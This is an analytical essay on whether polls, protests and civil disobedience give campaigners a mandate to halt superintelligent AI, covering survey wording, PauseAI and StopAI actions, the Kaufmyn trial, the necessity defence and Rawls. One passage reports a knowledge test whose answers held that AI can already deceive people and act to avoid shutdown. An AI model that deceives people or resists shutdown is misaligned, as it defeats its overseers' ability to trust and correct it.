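In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 5% of respondents chose development "as quickly as possible" and roughly another 11% chose normal business processes. The report's headline claim that "only 5%" support the status quo of fast, unregulated development is misleading, because normal business processes are arguably a better description of the status quo. Tegmark went further and said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% includes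 those 11%, along with everyone who was ambiguous or unsure.

The 64% also depends heavily on the answer options. Hardly anyone wants a dangerous machine built before somebody has checked it, so "only after confirmation" is an easy choice, and many AI executives would make it too. An AI company could announce just as accurately that half of Americans would accept superhuman AI, by adding the 16% who supported it to the 34% who want it confirmed safe first. That 34% is also counted in the 64%.

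A separate question let people support more than one approach to advanced AI. Slow, heavily regulated development drew 73% support, and an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe drew 64%. Those figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% backed both. Some people might want a pause followed by heavy regulation, but the answers don't show which they would choose if they could have only one. Regulating advanced AI like software also drew more support than an immediate pause, but the institute's summary mentions the pause and omits software-style regulation.

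### What independent pollsters found

Pollsters with no stake in the Statement mostly ask about the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February, and YouGov (2026) asked a similar question for The Economist in May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the full breakdown of that poll.

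| Poll of US adults, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| Ortutay and Sanders, AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

All three polls found a clear majority that crosses party lines. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. But 16% of Pew's respondents were "not sure", while the other two polls left almost nobody undecided, so about one American in six may have no view until a pollster asks for one.

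Thinking AI is moving too fast is also different from wanting it stopped. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarized its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That result fits support for a licensing law at least as well as support for a halt.

Americans have become more negative about AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share who think the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, and the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. Gallup (2026), in its survey with Bentley University, found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years, most of all among young adults. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, 63% of respondents wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence.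 That is close to the Future of Life Institute's 64%, but the questions differed, so comparing the two results can't show whether opinion has changed.

In British polls, support for restricting AI depends heavily on the wording. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) found that only 21% of UK adults thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. Yet a ban on new AI research was the only policy in the survey that more people called a bad idea than a good one. A year later, 60% of the 2,344 British adults polled by ControlAI and YouGov favoured a narrower ban on developing "smarter-than-human" models (Perrigo, *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*, 2025). ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) puts support for halting the "quick development" of superintelligence at 73%. The public seems to dislike superintelligence but like AI research, and a halt to frontier AI would affect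 both.

King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports an April survey of 2,000 UK adults by the polling firm Opinium. Two-thirds (66%) wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slows development. Two professors who ran the study read the results differently. Elena Simperl said that the British public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI", while Bobby Duffy said that its instinct is to "move more carefully". Their disagreement is a reason for campaigners to be cautious about claiming that the public wants AI slowed.

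### Asking humanity

Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, said in the press release that nobody developing these systems had been asking humanity whether this was OK. "We did," he added, "and they think it's unacceptable." The institute had surveyed 2,000 Americans, so its poll did not measure opinion in other countries.

American opinion is a poor guide to opinion in the rest of the world. In a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, people in the United States and Canada were the most negative about whether AI would make society better, according to GZERO Media (2026). Nigerians were the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Across the countries covered in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025,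 although 52% said the products made them nervous. Unease about speed extends beyond the United States to at least one other rich country, Australia, where 66% of women and 59% of men thought AI was moving too fast, according to Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026).

These cross-country surveys asked about AI in general, and a Nigerian who expects AI to help the economy could still oppose superintelligence. Campaigners can fairly say that nobody has shown that the world opposes them, but they can't claim that it supports them. If most Indians and Nigerians turned out to want faster AI progress, a halt imposed by the US government based on American polls would violate the all-affected principle about as badly as AI companies do now.

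### From a poll to a mandate

The institute called its results a "clear mandate", but the mandate it described was to "advance cautiously and responsibly", educate the public and involve scientific institutions, which is much weaker than a prohibition. The poll also wasn't a vote, since the respondents didn't know they were deciding anything and nobody has to live with their answers. At best, a poll is evidence of what people would agree to if asked properly.

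The quality of the evidence depends partly on who gathered it, and the Future of Life Institute had been calling for a pause for two years before it released this survey. But independent pollsters find majorities of about the same size. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), for example, found that 65% of Americans, including majorities of both parties and of independents, think the government has done too little to regulate AI. These polls are good evidence that the institute didn't invent the public's worry, but they don't confirm its result on superintelligence, because the pollsters asked about regulation and speed.

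Many respondents also know little about the subject. In 2024, 40% of UK adults were unaware that leading laboratories aimed to build superintelligence, and someone who learns this from a pollster's description gives an opinion on it a minute later. Campaigners reply that knowledge makes people more cautious. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do, and 72% of high scorers opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the test's correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Anyone who believes both will naturally be more worried, so the test partly measured worry. People who called themselves experts, or who used AI often, were friendlier to the companies.

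Majorities still favor caution on AI when pollsters mention a downside to slowing it. This gives campaigners stronger support than questions about speed alone, which encourage people to answer "too fast". Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77% of Americans wanted companies to take their time over AI and "get it right the first time", even if that delayed breakthroughs. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 59% favored strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% favored minimal regulation to promote innovation.

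These drawbacks are mild, though, and the alternatives are worded favorably, with phrases like "careful" and "get it right" that don't describe a halt. A harder question would be whether governments should stop the training of more capable AI for five years, even if some people die of diseases that it would have cured and China might not stop. The Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 43% of Americans think it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% think it not too important or not important at all. The 43% and the share who think AI is moving too fast add up to more than 100%, so some people must hold both views, and a real halt would force them to choose.

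People also don't always vote on their opinions about AI. A few weeks after its poll on speed, YouGov (2026) found that 38% of Americans expected AI to affect their lives only a little or not at all, and politicians can safely ignore a view that voters hold weakly. Campaigners can reply that if neither party offers what people want, we can't tell from their votes how much they want it. This is plausible, since 39% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well. The Public First survey also gives it some support, because just over a third of respondents ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration.

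Even people who care about a pause and support it may want different things. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that supporters include people worried about jobs, the environment, the power of technology companies and extinction, and that they would split over the details. He thinks a pause is unlikely to pass. If one did, he expects that the jobs and anti-tech factions would shape it and settle for a domestic moratorium without the treaty that safety campaigners need. This doesn't make the support illegitimate, since people in every large majority have different reasons. But PauseAI can't assume that a truck driver who fears self-driving trucks supports its treaty.

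Some people who tell pollsters that AI should slow down still use it. In the US, 49% of adults now use chatbots, according to Pew, and 63% think AI is advancing too quickly, so at least 12% do both. In Britain, 48% would rather avoid AI, but more people expect to use it in future than don't. These positions are consistent, because people can use AI without consenting to it. Accelerationists might still hope that familiarity will win people over. Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute* gives that hope some support, reporting that more than half of Britons with no experience of AI saw it as a risk, against a quarter of regular users. In the US, however, attitudes have soured while use has risen, and people under 30 are more likely than older Americans to expect AI to harm society.

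### What deliberation could add

A citizens' assembly would avoid several of these problems. Its members are chosen by lot to resemble the population, and they hear evidence from both sides and debate it before they vote. The organisers can compare members' views before and after. If support for a halt lasted through a week of hearing from oncologists, chip engineers and people like Yudkowsky, it would be much better evidence of buy-in than replies to a text-message poll. If support fell sharply, the campaigners would have to stop citing the polls.

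The companies' consultations, including Meta's forums, don't provide this evidence because the companies never asked participants whether anyone should build superintelligence. The organisers of an assembly on halting AI would have to ask that directly, explain the drawbacks of each answer, and include a licensing system among the options. They would also have to be acceptable to both sides, which rules out the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI.

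Much of the public would hand decisions about AI to people it didn't elect. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations and national regulators. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 400 American voters and 120 AI researchers. More than half of each group wanted treaties, intergovernmental bodies and NGOs to manage the risks, while only about 26% of the voters would trust technology companies to do so. Delegating the decision in this way wouldn't be guardianship in Dahl's sense if voters could take the power back, but the public's willingness to do it is awkward for anyone who objects to PauseAI only because nobody voted for it.

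## Protest and lawbreaking

Protesting takes more time than answering a poll, and far fewer people do it. On 20 October 2026 activists held a walkout across 50 US cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. About two dozen of them rallied outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). One of their signs read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech". Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour unions launched in August, organised the walkout.

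Hundreds of people joined a PauseAI march in London in late November 2026, as they had in February, according to Anadolu's *Protestuesit në Londër kërkojnë kufizime në IA-në e avancuar*. PauseAI's Berlin rally in September 2026 was one of the first of its kind in Germany. A 2026 Walsroder Zeitung article is headlined *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* ("Why worry about AI brings so few people onto the streets").

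Turnout is low partly because one more marcher changes almost nothing, so even someone who badly wants a halt can reasonably stay at home. Low turnout is therefore weak evidence of how many people agree with the marchers, though better evidence of how much those people care. If all 50 rallies had been as small as San Francisco's, about 1,200 people would have taken part nationwide, a tiny fraction of the Americans who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

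Small protests can have large effects. In the late 1990s, small groups campaigning against genetically modified crops got a lot of press in Europe, and the European Union then stopped approving new crops for several years. But those campaigners had allies in government, and mad cow disease had already made shoppers nervous about food. Two dozen people have the same right to hold up signs as two million, and their number matters only if they claim to speak for the public.

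### The hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, who had co-founded StopAI and recently left it, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. The next day he delivered a letter to Dario Amodei. According to California Insider, he asked Amodei to stop developing advanced AI and do everything in his power to end the global race. If Amodei refused, he was to meet Reichstadter and explain why he thought he had "the right to put our society in danger".

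Reichstadter lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. He got no reply and stopped because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, had started a similar strike outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days after him, and Denys Sheremet joined it. Trazzi stopped after about a week, when he had fainted and two doctors had advised him to stop. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Sheremet planned to continue. Morgan (2026) reports that the strikes got plenty of press but neither company responded.

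A hunger strike puts more pressure on its target than an argument does, but it isn't coercion in the normal sense of threatening to harm someone unless they comply. Reichstadter was the only person in physical danger from his strike, and Amodei could ignore him without losing much, and did. A hunger strike shows that the striker is sincere, but it gives no new reason to think AI is dangerous. The pressure comes from the prospect of being blamed for a death. If that pressure worked reliably, anyone willing to starve could veto a company's or a government's plans. For example, an accelerationist with a sick child could fast outside a ministry until it lifted an AI ban.

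Reichstadter's second request is easier to defend. A company that says its product might kill everyone owes the public an explanation for building it, and asking for a meeting doesn't override anybody's decision.

### The blockade and the trial

Reichstadter had met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI, which forbids its members to break the law. The two wanted to use civil disobedience, which is open, non-violent and conscientious lawbreaking intended to change a law or policy, so they started StopAI. Its members blocked OpenAI's doors several times between October 2024 and February 2025.

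The last of these blockades led to the conviction. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* gives the prosecution's account. On 22 February 2025, protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. When Wynd Kaufmyn and others refused, the police cited them and cut the chain.

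Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Kirchner. In November 2025 an investigator for the defence walked on stage at a public event in San Francisco and served Sam Altman with a subpoena. StopAI announced that for the first time "a jury of normal people" would consider whether AI threatened humanity with extinction. Levy (2025) reported in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* that the court had postponed the trial, which was due to start that month. In December the court quashed the subpoena, so Altman didn't have to testify.

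Kaufmyn was the first StopAI member to stand trial in San Francisco. In June 2026 a jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. She had faced up to a year in jail, but the judge sentenced her to 14 days. She expected to serve about half of that and reported to jail in August.

Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, condemned the sentence on behalf of the human rights group HRRC and called for peaceful protest to be protected. Jail seems harsh for a 69-year-old who hurt nobody. But the police had offered to let her keep protesting within sight of the door she was blocking, so she was jailed for blocking it rather than for what she said about AI.

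### The necessity defence

Kaufmyn hardly disputed the facts. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to use the necessity defence, a plea that the defendant broke the law to prevent a greater and imminent harm. Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), the state's model instruction for juries, requires a defendant to prove six things, each more likely than not:

1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
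2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her acts didn't create a greater danger than the one she avoided.
4. She actually believed that the acts were necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed so too.
6. She hadn't substantially contributed to the emergency.

A jury considers the defence only if the judge finds substantial evidence for it. It is unclear whether the judge in Kaufmyn's case did. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) shows that the question was still open when the trial began. Kaufmyn guessed then that the trial would last ten days if the judge allowed the defence and less if not. The prosecutors' announcement of the verdict doesn't mention the defence. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026) reports that the jury wasn't convinced that her fear justified breaking the law.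 That suggests the jurors heard the argument in some form, but it doesn't establish how the judge told them to treat it.

The defence would probably have failed anyway. On 30 April 2026, weeks before the verdict, a California appeals court ruled that the animal rights activist Wayne Hsiung couldn't plead necessity. His group had entered poultry farms to remove suffering birds, and the court found their months of preparation hard to reconcile with an emergency. Simpson, in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, adds that Hsiung hadn't tried a legal procedure for reporting cruelty. The StopAI protesters had also planned ahead, since they brought a chain and a padlock. Hsiung could at least point to particular birds that were suffering that day, whereas the harm StopAI feared most depended on a machine that nobody had built.

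California courts' limits on the necessity defence also bear directly on legitimacy, because they depend on who may set public policy. According to the opinion in *People v. Hsiung* (2026), reproduced on animallaw.info, judges look to public policy to decide whether the defence is available, and only the legislature can declare that policy. So a court won't excuse a woman who hoards cats to save them from being put down, since state law expressly allows vets to do it. AI is a less clear case because legislators have mostly left frontier AI alone, which isn't the same as approving it. Still, a judge who excused the blockade would come close to making AI policy.

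Hsiung did win on a narrower point. The appeals court held that a sincere but mistaken belief in necessity can show that a defendant lacked the specific intent that some crimes require. It reversed his conviction for trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, one of the offences the jury convicted Kaufmyn of, but upheld his conviction for refusing to leave. Hsiung had written opinions from lawyers to support his belief, and a StopAI member without them would have a harder time making the same argument. *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026) reports that both Hsiung and California's attorney general have asked the state's Supreme Court to review the ruling. The attorney general's office complained that the ruling makes "a defendant's own moral code a defense".

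Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said the verdict against Kaufmyn rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". That reads too much into the verdict, and her office's account describes no danger to anyone. The verdict establishes that Kaufmyn committed four crimes. If the judge excluded the necessity defence, the jurors never had to decide whether AI was dangerous, and if the judge allowed it, they could have accepted the whole argument about extinction and still convicted her because she could have moved to the pavement. An acquittal wouldn't have shown that the public wants a halt either, since twelve jurors can't decide AI policy for everyone else.

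### Rawls's conditions

A guilty defendant can still have been morally right. Most people now think the Black students who sat at whites-only lunch counters were. The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of when such lawbreaking is justified in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His account applies to a society that is roughly democratic and just but has some serious injustices. Rawls saw civil disobedience as a way for a minority to ask the majority to reconsider. He thought it should be public and non-violent, and that protesters should accept the legal consequences and should normally have tried lawful means first.

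The blockade was clearly public, since the protesters sat in front of the door they had chained and waited for the police. It was also non-violent in the ordinary sense. But Rawls thought that interfering with other people's liberties obscures the protesters' message, and the chain was meant to keep employees out. It probably kept out few, because 22 February 2025 was a Saturday.

Kaufmyn accepted her punishment. Before the trial she said she was "willing to accept the consequences", and she later went to jail. She fought the charges and thought the wrong person was being locked up, but Rawls's condition doesn't require protesters to agree with the verdict. Reichstadter told Levy that he too was willing to go to jail. Police later arrested him outside OpenAI for allegedly defying an order to stay away, though he was at least acting openly. Kirchner failed to appear in court, so not all three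 defendants met the condition.

The condition about lawful means is the hardest to meet. PauseAI was less than two years old when StopAI chained the doors, and StopAI was even younger. Lawful campaigning has since won ControlAI support in the British Parliament, and in November 2026 four nonprofits sued five AI companies to freeze frontier development (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). StopAI could reply that no law has passed and that the lawsuit may fail. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers were sceptical of such cases. But a lawful route can be adequate even if it fails, since otherwise anyone who lost a vote could claim to have no lawful alternative left.

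Rawls allowed that in extreme cases people needn't try lawful means first, and extinction is about as extreme as a case can be. But he was thinking of clear injustices, such as denying a minority the vote, which the majority could recognise by its own principles. StopAI's claim that AI will kill everyone is a disputed prediction. The complaint that companies are imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it fits Rawls's account better, because even someone who puts the risk at 1% can accept that complaint. The blockade looks like a defensible, if premature, appeal to the public on that ground.

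StopAI's own justification was more ambitious. In KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, the group claims a "right of necessity to take nonviolent direct action" against an imminent threat to people's lives. This is a claim of self-defence, and it conflicts with Rawls's account, in which protesters ask the majority to reconsider and must accept its answer, at least for a while. Someone stopping a murderer doesn't wait for a majority to agree. The blockade is easier to excuse because it had no chance of keeping OpenAI shut. If StopAI had been able to do that, and had done it, a few dozen people would have been imposing a halt on everyone else.

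### The dispute over tactics

Some sharp critics of these protests are themselves worried about AI. Eevee (2024) asked the Effective Altruism Forum, *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* Marcus Abramovitch replied that "juvenile stunts" make everyone working on AI safety look less serious, and that he preferred drafting legislation and doing technical research. He also recalled protesters calling Altman and Amodei evil, but when others asked for evidence, he produced a video of them chanting that Amodei and Demis Hassabis were "reckless". Ben West thought the chant was pretty tame for a protest.

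Matrice Jacobine, another commenter, objected to blockades in particular. Jacobine argued that climate protesters could point to a scientific consensus, and that people who block an AI company's office without one will look like a "doomsayer caricature". Greg Colbourn, the PauseAI US donor, answered that AI was roughly where climate science stood in the late 1980s, with much less time left. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, asked how people thought such consensuses formed, and suggested that acting as though the issue matters is part of the process. That may be true of public opinion, but it describes science less well, because a scientific consensus has value only if researchers reached it without public pressure.

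At StopAI's press conference before the trial, the AI researcher David Krueger, who founded the nonprofit Evitable, urged people to take non-violent direct action immediately. He said the AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads".

Research on other movements supports both sides to some extent. In experiments that Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published in 2020, people who read about highly disruptive protests, such as blocking traffic, tended to support the movement less than people who read about milder ones. But a disruptive group may increase support for moderate groups in the same movement. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway around London in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. On this evidence,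 StopAI's blockades might reduce support for StopAI and increase it for PauseAI if the public can tell the two apart, but many people probably can't because the names are so similar.

The blockade attracted little lasting attention. About 20 members came to the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that came in response to StopAI's press release. Her jailing drew much more coverage, including from as far away as Israel and an interview from jail on Democracy Now!. Other activists have kept using the tactic. Khan reports that more than 30 students occupied a Washington building that houses an OpenAI lobbying office, and that police arrested 13 of them. But publicity doesn't show that the public supports the protesters, and no poll has measured whether Kaufmyn's sentence changed anyone's mind.

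### Allegations of violence

In November 2025 StopAI's leader, Matthew Hall, was moving the group away from talking only about extinction, because he thought people shut down when they get too scared. Kirchner reportedly disliked the change. According to Morgan, Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting, came back to ask for access to the group's money and, when refused, hit Hall several times in the head. Hall said Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, but StopAI expelled him, and he then disappeared.

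A StopAI member told the police that the 27-year-old might be a danger to people at AI companies. The police passed on a warning that he was potentially violent, and OpenAI locked down its offices. These remain allegations, and StopAI's members said they knew of no specific threat. Friends said he was under great strain and feared that AI would hurt his sister. StopAI publicly reaffirmed its commitment to non-violence. PauseAI condemned his actions and said it had "no affiliation with him or his organization". Months later, at a press conference, Kaufmyn was still asking him to get in touch.

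Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to StopAI, also drew a lesson about activists' message, asking them to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. That message came into question again in April 2026, when police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, on suspicion of trying to firebomb Altman's home. He had allegedly written a manifesto about extinction, and Fortune (2026) reported that some people online blamed "AI doomers" for the attack. He had also been active on PauseAI's Discord server, but PauseAI and StopAI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member, according to a separate Fortune report (2026).

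A movement isn't responsible for everyone who shares its fears, and StopAI's call to the police is good evidence that it meant what it said about non-violence. But the self-defence argument is hard to reconcile with that commitment. Most people think that someone with a gun to their head may use force, so if Krueger's comparison were literally true, it would be hard to explain why activists must go no further than using a padlock. StopAI can say that violence wouldn't work or, as its members did at a vigil that winter, that the lives of AI company employees are sacred too. A more basic reply is that the activists might be wrong about the danger, and that people who might be wrong shouldn't take irreversible steps on everyone's behalf, which is also StopAI's argument against OpenAI.
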